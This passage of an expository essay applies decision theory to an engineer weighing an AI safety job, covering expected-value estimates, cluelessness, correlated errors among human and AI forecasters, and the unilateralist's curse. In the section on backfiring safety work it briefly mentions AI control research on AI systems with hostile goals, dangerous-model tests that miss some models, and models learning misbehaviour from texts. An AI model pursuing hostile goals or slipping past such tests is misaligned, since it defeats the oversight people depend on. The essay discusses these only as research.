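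Walking to work instead of driving, for example, makes the air cleaner but is inconvenient. If 10,000 people walk, they bring roughly 10,000 times the benefit of one walker and suffer 10,000 times the inconvenience, so whether the benefit justifies the inconvenience should usually not depend on how many people walk. Yet people may think that it does for 10,000 people but not for one.

The researchers found this pattern among adults and children, in individualist and collectivist populations, and among elected policymakers, lawyers and judges. It appeared whether different people judged the two cases or the same person judged both. It also affected real decisions about how other participants should spend bonus payments.

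Someone who agrees with Budolfson might defend the participants by saying that one walker could have less than the average effect. Five of the experiments address this with scenarios in which each additional person achieves less than the one before. Participants still tended to favor group action, and that preference is hard to defend when a lone walker does more good than the average member of the group.

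The proposed explanation, which resembles Glover's size illusion, is that people compare one walker's contribution with a whole city's pollution, which makes it seem small, but don't compare the inconvenience of a long walk with anything so large. According to Arithmetic of Compassion's *Overcoming Pseudoinefficacy with the Collective Aggregation Effect*, Camilleri and Larrick similarly found that people thought an action would be more effective when a message added up its benefits over many people.

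Lewis and colleagues concluded that people underestimate what one person can do. The inconsistency alone doesn't prove this, because the participants might have overestimated what the group can do. A person can check their judgment by asking whether an action would be worthwhile if 10,000 people did it, then dividing both the resources required and the benefits by 10,000.

### When ignorance costs nothing

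A 2026 essay argues that most people have little selfish reason to hold accurate beliefs about AI risk. It compares them to voters, who seldom study policy because their votes are so unlikely to matter. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan extends this reasoning to beliefs. People who buy bad fruit find out and bear the loss, but voters with false beliefs about monetary policy lose almost nothing, so they can believe whatever feels good. The essay argues that the same is true of AI, because an ordinary person's opinion won't change whether a catastrophe happens, but an unpopular opinion can make them look unhinged.

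Employees of AI companies have more influence and stronger incentives to ignore the danger. The essay suggests that even if the average employee raised the risk of extinction by 0.001 percent, they could rationally treat this as zero. That is plausible for someone who cares only about themselves, since many people would accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of death for a very well-paid job. But 0.001 percent is 10 microdooms, or 80,000 expected deaths among people alive today. An employee who gives other people's lives even a small fraction of the weight they give their own can't rationally treat that as zero.

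The same is true of a voter deciding whether to read about the ballot measure. If a few evenings of study would raise their chance of picking the right side from 80 to 90 percent, the expected benefit of their vote would rise by 0.00001 microdooms. This would reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100 billion, which is too little for a selfish person to give up an evening. But across everyone alive, it would save 0.08 lives in expectation, equivalent to a $400 donation.

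The essay says that it counts only the interests people act on, and that these can include other people's welfare. It therefore plausibly explains why so many people ignore AI risk, and it proposes institutions that reward unselfish behavior as the remedy. It doesn't give someone who already wants to help a reason to remain ignorant.

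## When an action might do harm

The engineer's estimate of 0.9 microdooms averted, which already allows for the next candidate on the employer's list, assumes that safety work either helps or does nothing. But some of it may raise the risk. Let p be the chance that the move helps, b the number of microdooms it averts if it does, and h the number it adds if it does harm. The expected number averted is

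p × b − (1 − p) × h.

Suppose the move has a 90 percent chance of averting 0.9 microdooms and a 10 percent chance of adding the same number. Its expected value is 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72 microdooms averted. If the possible harm is nine times as large (8.1 microdooms), the expected value is zero. Any larger harm makes the *sign* of the move negative, meaning that its expected effect is bad.

An action breaks even when the possible harm is p ÷ (1 − p) times the benefit, where p is the probability that the action helps. Someone who is 99 percent sure of helping can accept a possible harm up to 99 times as large as the benefit, but someone who is 60 percent sure can accept one only 1.5 times as large.

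If someone else would otherwise take the job, an engineer who takes it adds less harm as well as less benefit. The exception is harm from the engineer's own carelessness, which a more careful substitute would not have caused. If the engineer's present job also adds to the risk, leaving it is a benefit of the move.

### How safety work could backfire

A technique that makes an AI model more reliable also makes it more useful, so safety research can speed up AI development. The safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan and the scientist Michael Nielsen have raised this concern. The danger is greatest if safety is the harder problem and more people want to work on capabilities than on safety, because capabilities researchers may then benefit more from a published discovery than safety researchers do.

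A very small acceleration of AI progress would cancel the engineer's benefit. At the invented rate used earlier for Anthropic's delay, an extra year of preparation lowers the risk by 10,000 microdooms, so bringing dangerous AI forward by 47 minutes would cancel the engineer's 0.9 microdooms. If 10,000 people do the research that drives AI progress and each contributes equally, each one brings dangerous AI forward by about 53 minutes a year, which adds one microdoom. If the engineer's safety research helped developers a tenth as much, it would add 0.1 microdooms a year and cancel the benefit after nine years.

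Warnings about AI may have sped up its development too. Alexander Berger, a grantmaker, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, have suggested that early talk of superintelligence may have helped create the companies now trying to build it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has raised the possibility that AI models learn to misbehave from the many texts predicting that they will. The evidence about the companies is historical, and nobody can observe whether other people would have founded similar ones a year later without that talk.

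Safety work can also reassure people too much. Critics of AI control, which is research on using AI systems safely even if they have hostile goals, worry that companies with good control methods will become complacent about the goals themselves. Too much reassurance can do harm even when a method works. Suppose a company has no test for dangerous models and is nervous enough to release only 20 percent of them. If it adopts a test that catches 70 percent and trusts it completely, it will release the other 30 percent. Evidence of this harm is hard to get because it requires knowing what the company would have released without the test.

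Finally, research can displace something better. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves cites a similar worry, that governments in poor countries may provide fewer health services when charities pay for them. Suppose the engineer's move inspires a friend to follow, and the friend gives up a project that would have averted 2 microdooms for a job that averts 0.9. The friend then averts 1.1 fewer microdooms, a loss greater than the 0.9 the engineer averts. This harm is the easiest to investigate, since the engineer can ask people in the field what they would otherwise be doing.

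### Why a rough estimate should shrink

An estimate made from rough inputs needs another correction, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high. Holden Karnofsky argues for this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly pick the second, because three reviews are weak evidence that a restaurant is exceptional.

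BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, corrected for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three perfect reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

The imaginary reviews stand for a *prior*, which is what a person believes before seeing the estimate. Dario Amodei, long before running Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. Let the prior have mean m and standard deviation s (a measure of spread), and let the estimate be X, with an error whose standard deviation is e. Then

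adjusted value = (m/s² + X/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²).

This is an average of the prior and the estimate, weighted toward the more precise one. When the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it simplifies to X ÷ (1 + e²).

| Estimate | Error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | about 0.01 |

In the last two rows, the error is as large as the estimate, and the larger estimate ends up with the lower value after adjustment. Karnofsky therefore objects to people who multiply an extravagant estimate by 10 percent or 1 percent and call the result conservative. The right reduction depends on how rough the estimate is and how far it is from the prior, and it can be much larger than either of these.

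The formula assumes that both the prior and the error follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that the person knows how large the error is likely to be. Toby Ord replied in the comments that the normal distribution is wrong for some of these cases, including Pascal's mugging. If extreme values are more common than a bell curve allows, a high estimate should shrink less. Ord also pointed out that Karnofsky's criticism of a way of calculating expected value is no reason to stop maximizing it.

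Choosing the prior is harder than applying the formula. BeerAdvocate can calculate the average score of its beers, but nobody knows the average good done by a charity, or whether the relevant average is for deworming charities, health charities or all charities. Another commenter, David Barry, started from an estimate that a certain treatment saves a life for $100 and assumed that this was among the best 5 percent of results. On that assumption, a typical charity saves a life for about $260 if the middle 95 percent of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, and for about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

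The engineer has the same problem. Suppose the estimate of 0.72 microdooms has an error of 3 and the prior mean is zero. The adjusted estimate is 0.07 if careers in AI safety typically differ by about 1 microdoom, and 0.66 if they typically differ by 10. The engineer has little evidence for choosing between these priors.

With a prior mean of zero, the adjustment shrinks a benefit but can't turn it into a harm, so it matters most when the alternative is well measured. Suppose the engineer could instead stay put and give $20,000 a year to health charities for ten years, saving about 40 lives. An adjusted benefit of 0.07 microdooms would still save more than 500 lives of people alive today, in expectation. But with an error of 10 and the narrower prior, that figure drops to about 57, which is too close to 40 to show which option is better.

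Someone who suspects that ambitious AI projects usually do slight harm should start with a prior mean below zero. A favorable but rough estimate may then still leave the adjusted value negative.

### When nobody can tell the sign

Every action has effects that nobody can foresee. In one of Greaves's examples, a person who stops to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. That changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and one of those children's descendants might become a murderous dictator. These effects don't necessarily cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects of equal size, each equally likely to be good or bad, the gap between the total good and the total bad will average about 80 times the size of one effect.

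Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and argues that it needn't bother anyone making a decision. Walking past the old lady could just as plausibly lead to a dictator as helping her, so the two possibilities cancel out in the expected value.

This argument assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favor one, a rule that can lead to contradictions. Suppose you know only that a book's cover is a single color. The rule makes the chance of red one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten named colors, including red. Greaves concedes that the rule needs limits but thinks it clearly applies to the case of the old lady. A discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

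In *complex cluelessness*, a person has specific reasons to think an action's indirect effects could be very good, specific reasons to think they could be very bad, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, malaria nets save children's lives, which also changes the future population size. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and serious arguments that it would be bad. This effect could be larger than the direct benefit to the children. Having inconclusive arguments on both sides doesn't justify treating good and bad effects as equally likely. AI safety work is also a case of complex cluelessness, because it could backfire in specific ways that have no counterpart in staying in an ordinary software job.

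One response is to use *imprecise probabilities*, which means keeping every probability that the evidence allows instead of choosing one. Suppose the engineer can't rule out any figure from 40 to 95 percent for the chance that the move helps, and that the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit. The expected effect then ranges from adding 0.18 microdooms to averting 0.81.

Greaves sets out three rules for choosing in such a case. The most liberal rule permits an option unless another is better on every admissible probability, so the engineer may either move or stay. The strictest forbids an option if another is better on even one admissible probability, so it forbids both moving and staying. The third gives no definite answer about whether the engineer may move. Greaves also allows that a rational person may have to settle on one probability, which would make these rules unnecessary.

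### Unawareness and the AI pause

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, goes further in *Cluelessness* (2026), concluding that no choice can be justified by its total consequences for everyone. To prefer A to B on those grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an idealized version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value. DiGiovanni thinks people never have such a reason because they always understand the consequences too coarsely.

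Part of the trouble is *unawareness*. Some consequences have never occurred to anyone, and people can describe others only vaguely. "AI takes over", for example, covers futures that differ enormously in value. Any single number for an action's value would therefore be arbitrary. DiGiovanni represents the value as a range, and ranks A above B only if A is better on every admissible way of weighting the possibilities. A can be better even if the ranges overlap, for example if A's value runs from −5 to 5 but is always one point higher than B's on the same weighting.

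A pause in AI development, for example, might help or do harm. It might give safety researchers time to catch up and governments time to prepare. But it might come too early, when AI models are still too unlike the dangerous ones for research done during it to be useful later. Chips and ideas might accumulate, so that progress speeds up sharply when the pause ends. Careful companies might also obey the pause while reckless ones carry on.

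Suppose someone weighs all this and concludes that the chance a pause would lower the risk could reasonably be put anywhere from 35 to 60 percent, and that the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit. An open letter calling for a pause then grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, which justifies raising the estimate by one percentage point. Someone who had started at exactly 50 percent would now favor the pause, but the first person's range would become 36 to 61 percent, and they still couldn't say whether a pause is better than none.

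DiGiovanni's argument applies only to impartial concern for everyone, so people can still choose on the basis of honesty, compassion or other values. An engineer who accepts the argument might take the safety job because the work is interesting, or refuse it because the employer also builds dangerous systems.

DiGiovanni's evidence includes past reversals in judgments about what does good or harm. For instance, faster technological progress long looked good for humanity, but it looks worse if its main effect now is to bring dangerous AI sooner. These reversals are a good reason to expect more, but they don't show that no action can be judged good or bad on balance. If one in four confident judgments had turned out wrong, a new one would still be a useful guide. But nobody has counted how many did, and the largest consequences are still in the future.

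### Choosing despite the uncertainty

In August 2026 an online forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays and did not significantly change the minds of the three judges, one of whom was DiGiovanni.

The simplest reply is to use a best guess anyway. Nate Soares argues that people have to choose something, so they can't avoid comparing their options. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give them a reason to prefer any option. For example, a person at an unmarked fork in the road has to go left or right, but that doesn't help them work out which way the village is.

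Another defense of best guesses is that unawareness affects everyday decisions too. Nobody can list every possible effect of eating a sandwich, yet people don't consider themselves clueless about whether to eat one. DiGiovanni replies that people understand sandwiches fairly well and have a long record of eating them safely, whereas efforts to improve the whole future have neither advantage. That difference is real, but it is a matter of degree. The engineer's job lies in between, since people know a good deal about how companies adopt research and much less about what happens afterward.

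People who refuse to rank their options may also lose out through a series of trades. Suppose someone can't rank job B against job A or against a slightly worse-paid version of A. They might swap A for B and then B for the worse-paid version of A, ending up worse off than when they started. According to DiGiovanni, this objection depends on the principle that past choices should not affect present ones. A person who remembers giving up the better-paid job can refuse the second swap.

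An engineer who accepts best guesses would choose one figure from the 40 to 95 percent range. The midpoint, 67.5 percent, gives an expected 0.315 microdooms averted, so the engineer should move.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place in the competition, thinks justification comes in degrees. Suppose the move's value runs from 0.0001 microdooms added to 0.9 averted. DiGiovanni's rule doesn't rank it above doing nothing, because one extreme weighting makes it very slightly harmful. Vinding suggests measuring how much better A is than B by

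(midpoint of A − midpoint of B) ÷ (half the width of A + half the width of B).

If staying put counts as zero, this nearly harmless move scores 0.9998. The engineer's wider range, from adding 0.18 to averting 0.81, scores 0.64. The engineer would therefore have a fairly good reason to move, but also a reason to keep looking for ways the move could go wrong.

Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, doubted that anyone could define the ends of the ranges clearly enough for this to help. Clifton also objected that consequences common to both options can change which one ranks higher. Suppose A is worth 3, 0 and 0 on three weightings and B is worth 1 on all three. A has the higher midpoint, 1.5 to B's 1. Now suppose something unrelated, worth 0, 3 and 0 on the same weightings, will happen whatever the engineer does. A's values become 3, 3 and 0, and B's become 1, 4 and 1, so B now has the higher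 midpoint, 2.5 to A's 1.5. This seems a serious flaw in the formula, though other ways of measuring degrees might avoid it.

According to Aldred and Tremlett, Elliott Thornley argues in the winning essay that some options can be eliminated even without a single probability. Suppose that publishing a discovery is worth 10 on one weighting and −10 on another, keeping it secret is worth −10 on the first and 10 on the second, and a partial release is worth −5 on both. Neither publishing nor secrecy beats a partial release on both weightings, but flipping a coin to choose between them does, because it is worth 0 on both. The engineer can therefore rule out a partial release. Clifton's main reservation was that an option can survive this test and still have very little support. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice on one weighting and a terrible one on another.

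The last approach is to judge actions by the effects one can foresee. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to set aside, or "bracket", the effects a person is clueless about. *Bottom-up* bracketing leaves out each individual for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on everyone else. *Top-down* bracketing looks for the largest groups of people for whom the overall comparison is clear.

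Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can disagree. Suppose Ann loses 1 point if action A is taken. Depending on some unknown fact, either Ben gains 10 and Cal loses 8, or Ben loses 8 and Cal gains 10. Nobody can say whether either man should expect to gain, so bottom-up bracketing counts only Ann and rejects A. But Ben and Cal together always gain 2 points, so all three together always gain 1, and top-down bracketing accepts A. Bottom-up bracketing can thus reject an action that is certain to do more good than harm. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous competition entry, nevertheless defends the method on the grounds that only individuals have interests, so a group in which no member clearly gains should not outweigh Ann's complaint.

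Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that both versions of bracketing can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. They conclude that bracketing favors near-term causes over efforts to shape the distant future.

AI safety could still qualify as a near-term cause, because a catastrophe in the next few years would kill people who are alive now. But the engineer would have to be confident that the move helps those people. If the estimated range includes harm, the engineer should choose something with clearer benefits, such as donating to buy malaria nets. Even that advice may be wrong, because DiGiovanni notes that nets also seem to help some future people and harm others, and it remains unclear how to balance the effects on particular individuals.

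### When more investigation is worth it

If the engineer is willing to use probabilities, they can calculate what further inquiry is worth. With a 10 percent chance of harm as large as the benefit, moving immediately has an expected value of 0.72 microdooms averted. If an investigation could reveal for certain whether the move would do harm, the engineer would move only if it wouldn't, which raises the expected value to 0.81 microdooms. The information is worth the difference, 0.09 microdooms. If the engineer expects to work for ten years and the investigation takes three months, the delay reduces the expected value by about 0.018 microdooms, so the investigation is worthwhile.

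If the possible harm is nine times as large, acting immediately is worth nothing on average, and perfect information is worth the full 0.81. Gathering information is usually most valuable when the options look evenly matched and a mistake would have serious consequences.

Real investigations are less reliable. Suppose this one detects only half of the harmful cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of the good ones. A warning then raises the chance of harm from 10 to about 36 percent. If the harm and benefit are equal in size, the engineer should still move. Neither result would change the decision, so the investigation has no value and the engineer shouldn't wait for it. With the larger harm, the same warning would be a good reason to stay.

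The engineer should therefore begin with questions whose answers could change the decision, such as whether the employer's past research mainly helped make AI more powerful, or whether it has ever stopped a release. The engineer might be able to answer them, and still do some good, by taking a short contract with the team.

Vinding also recommends doing research to improve the estimates, and building up money and skills to use once people know more. Someone who accepts DiGiovanni's argument has less reason to expect this to help. Three months of interviews might narrow the engineer's range to between 0.1 microdooms added and 0.6 averted, which still includes both harm and benefit, and the interviews would also have unforeseen effects. Bracketing gives a more limited reason to investigate, since people could find out whether the effects on those alive today are clear enough to count.

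## When many people make the same estimate

An engineer who spends three months asking people in AI safety about the move may find that most of them agree. Their agreement is reassuring only if they reached their views independently. The engineer's own two estimates of the benefit, 0.9 and about 0.6 microdooms, were close partly because both used the same guess about replaceability. If that guess is wrong, the estimates have a *shared error*, a mistake that comes from relying on the same source, model or argument, and averaging them can't remove it.

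### How much twenty opinions are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If n estimates are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have correlation r, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. When r is 0, one person's error reveals nothing about anyone else's, and the n estimates are worth n. When r is 1, everyone makes the same error, and they are worth one. Twenty estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 20 ÷ 10.5, or 1.9.

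To see where the formula comes from, let σ² be the average squared error of a single estimate. The average of n independent estimates has an average squared error of σ²/n. If the errors are correlated, it is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r),

and dividing σ² by this gives the formula. A correlation of 0.5 could arise if half of σ² came from a mistake that everyone shares and half from mistakes of each person's own. In a large group the individual mistakes cancel out, but the shared one remains, however many people join.

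| Number of estimates | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 | Worth if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

The ceiling is 1/r, so no number of estimates with a correlation of 0.5 is worth more than 2.

The spread among estimates reflects only people's individual mistakes, not the ones they share, yet people often use it to judge how accurate the average is. If the errors in twenty estimates have a correlation of 0.5, a margin of error calculated from the spread alone will be about 4.6 times too narrow.

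Here r must be the correlation between errors, not the agreement between answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five AI models sorting software packages were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, based on how much more their votes clustered than chance would produce. By that method, five models that never made a mistake would count as one, because they would always agree. Nobody yet knows the right answer for AI catastrophe, so a person can't measure r directly and can only look at how the estimates came about.

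### How estimates come to share errors

Many people who estimate AI risk start from the same few documents, such as Carlsmith's six premises or the 2022 forecasting tournament. If one of these contains a mistake, every estimate based on it will too, just as anyone who borrowed the student's misattributed 0.75 percent would have repeated that error.

Deference to other people has a similar effect. In an invented example, Dana estimates a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Eli's own analysis gives 4 percent, but Eli respects Dana and publishes the average of the two, 12 percent. Fay's analysis gives 6 percent, and Fay averages it with both published figures to get 12.7 percent. A newcomer who averages the three published figures gets 14.9 percent, although the three original analyses average 10 percent. Dana's analysis gets two-thirds of the weight in the newcomer's average because Eli and Fay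 had each already counted it.

In an *information cascade*, people defer to others so much that their own evidence no longer affects what they say. Suppose that researchers announce one after another whether they think a safety method works, and that each has private evidence that is right 70 percent of the time. The first two follow their own evidence. If they agree, the third should go along with them even if their own evidence points the other way, since two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The third announcement therefore adds no information, which leaves the fourth researcher in the same position as the third. (If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the process starts again.) The group ends up unanimous based on two people's evidence, and it is wrong about 16 percent of the time. If a hundred researchers each reported their own evidence instead, the majority would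 almost never be wrong.

Shared evidence can mislead onlookers even when people never hear one another's views. *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* (Stickler, Ott and colleagues, 2023) models ideal observers who gradually receive both private and shared evidence and decide once they are sure enough. The first to decide was less accurate than a lone observer would have been, and early deciders could be up to 20 percent less accurate than late ones, though all were equally confident. Those still undecided probably have private evidence against the first decider's conclusion, or they would have decided too. A majority vote among the early deciders was only modestly more accurate. Real people are less consistent than these observers, but the result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the first few verdicts about a new AI model or an alarming incident.

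### Asking several AI models

An engineer who wants more opinions can put the question to several AI models in a few minutes, but the models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

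A comparison with random picking makes shared errors look more significant than they are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in a study of 38 models and still found more shared failure than chance would produce. They also tried to predict shared failure from the models' replies to open-ended questions. Differences in meaning did not help, but differences in text patterns, measured with a file-compression program, were more useful. Pairs of models whose text patterns differed most had about half as much shared failure as pairs whose patterns differed least.

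Taking a vote doesn't help much when the voters make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the majority often chose a different answer.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for correlated estimates, which Kohli credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, to nine models from seven companies that judged how pairs of sentences were related. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for unanimous independent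 judges with the same individual accuracy. Panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. The study treated the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' errors may have been defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

Two other experiments are closer to the engineer's problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unknown quantities from a few guesses. The models' average errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme cases. At 0.65, fifteen models give about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. Averaging one model's repeated answers to the same question reduces the random variation, but not the error the answers share.

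In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. That is probably too low, because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the result, where the result was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An event that nobody could have foreseen therefore shifts every forecaster's error in the same direction. Even two people who always picked random numbers close to 50 percent would have highly correlated errors.

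Spiro also checked whether the models' errors had spread to human forecasters on the Metaculus platform after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and found no sign of it. However, the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Before ChatGPT, the human forecasters tended to err on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across just five topics. That would make sense if the models had learned the errors from human writing. Someone who checks a common belief by asking an AI model may therefore get the same mistake back.

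Adding a model whose forecasts differ from the others' can improve a combined forecast more than adding a slightly more accurate model. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every permitted way of combining five forecasts from five models on 113 questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but leaving it out of the best combination lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, which gave similar forecasts to each other, lowered it by less than 0.1. With so few questions, the exact figures are uncertain. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, similarly found that models gave better estimates after discussing a question in groups, but that groups of copies of one model did not improve.

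### When anyone can act alone

Although shared errors make agreement less informative, they reduce the danger in decisions that one person or team can take alone. For example, one employee can leak the files needed to run a powerful AI model, and one research team can publish a dangerous technique. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that groups take such steps too often even if every member means well. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*. The person with the most favorable view of the step takes it, and the most favorable of many views is usually too favorable. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

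If N people can each take a harmful step, and each independently has a probability p of wrongly approving it, the chance that someone takes it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With ten people and a 5 percent chance of error each, that is 40 percent. If all ten make identical errors, it is only 5 percent, because either all of them approve the step or none does. (This concerns matching beliefs; matching decisions are a separate matter.)

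Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block something good. If a pause in AI development requires the consent of ten companies, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing, a worthwhile pause will fail about 40 percent of the time.

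In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested how people behave in such situations. Among the 1,518 participants in their eight experiments, elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers, judges and AI researchers responded to imagined scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. People often acted when a step looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes kept them from taking steps that looked good. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often, though the second reduced this when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

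In one game, one of two boxes contained a prize. The group opened box A unless at least one member chose box B. Each member received a private clue pointing to one box and was told the chance that the clue was right. Each member also chose how sure they needed to be before picking B. The figures below come from Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation that approximates the results with simple formulas.

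| Group size | How sure people needed to be | How sure they should have needed to be |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 10 | 76% | 90% |
| 50 | 77% | 97% |

People were about as cautious as they should have been in a group of three, but they hardly became more cautious as the group grew. If each of ten people acts on any clue that is at least 76 percent reliable, the group wrongly opens box B in 46 percent of the rounds where the prize is in box A. With a threshold of 90 percent, it does so in about 11 percent. The group then also misses some prizes in box B, but overall it finds the prize 90 percent of the time instead of 77. Raising the prize from one cent to a dollar increased people's threshold by only 4.4 percentage points.

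### Remedies and their costs

Suppose the engineer takes the safety job and discovers a method that makes AI models easier to control but also more capable. Several other teams may have found it and kept quiet. The engineer thinks publishing it would do good.

One remedy is to talk to the other teams first, since they may know something the engineer doesn't. But the engineer may not know who the other teams are, and explaining the method could spread it to people who would misuse it. Even if the teams do talk, they may still disagree, or the discussion may persuade everyone of the same mistake.

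The engineer could instead demand stronger evidence before acting alone. Suppose that, before anyone judges the question, publishing is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each team judges such questions correctly 95 percent of the time. The engineer's favorable judgment raises the chance that publishing is good to 95 percent. If one other team has independently decided against it, the chance falls back to 50 percent, and if two have, it falls to 5 percent. But if both teams relied on the same cautionary blog post, their refusals should count for little more than one.

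The engineer usually won't know what the others decided. If another team is going to publish anyway, the engineer's choice hardly matters. It matters most if everyone else has decided against publishing, so the engineer should ask whether publishing would still look good in that case. In one of the calculations by Bostrom and colleagues, two people should each act only if the benefit looks larger than about half a typical error, and four people only if it looks larger than a whole typical error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* points out that rational, well-meaning people would already make some adjustment like this, though they would still do far better by taking a vote. The participants in the box game did not adjust nearly enough.

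A majority vote works well when errors are independent. If ten people each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a harmful step, the chance that at least one approves it is about 40 percent, while the chance that at least six do is about 3 in a million. When their errors are identical, the chance that the step goes ahead is 5 percent with or without a vote. Shared errors therefore reduce both the unilateralist's curse and the benefit of voting.

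Deciding who votes is also difficult. Bostrom and colleagues note that the people able to take a step may be unrepresentative, since those who thought it dangerous may never have acquired the ability. In AI, a vote among the companies able to release a very powerful model would leave out everyone who refused to build one. Existing laws and customs can settle some cases without a vote, but there may be no law that covers every country. Scientists can also agree to pause their work. In 1974, American microbiologists suspended research that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference the next year could agree on guidelines.

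All these remedies can block good steps. Suppose each of ten people independently has a 40 percent chance of recognizing that a step would do good. Someone will almost certainly take the step if anyone may act alone, but it has only a 17 percent chance of being approved if it needs six votes. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among the people with access to them. *Against Multilateralism* (2019) gives the example of gene drives, which spread altered genes through a wild population and might eliminate malaria-carrying mosquitoes far faster than aid programs can. Controversy over releasing modified organisms could hold gene drives back.

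*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues from history that people who act without general consent have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people their contemporaries opposed, but suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They add that scholars in earlier centuries may have been too obedient, in which case a tendency to act alone brought them closer to the right balance. Nobody has counted enough cases to settle whether acting without consent has mostly done good.

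It seems sensible to require the most agreement for steps that nobody can undo, such as releasing an AI model that thousands of strangers could then copy. Less agreement seems necessary for a public warning like Coxon's, which people can answer or ignore.

### Checking where estimates come from

Anyone who collects estimates should trace each one to its source and count the sources instead of the people. Suppose, with invented figures, that the engineer finds twenty estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Twelve repeat a 5 percent figure from one report, five repeat a 10 percent figure from one survey, and the other three are separate analyses that give 20, 30 and 40 percent. The twenty estimates average 10 percent, but the five sources average 21 percent. If some of the twelve people who repeated the 5 percent figure checked the report's reasoning and would have rejected it if it were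 bad, their agreement adds some evidence for the report, though much less than twelve new analyses would.

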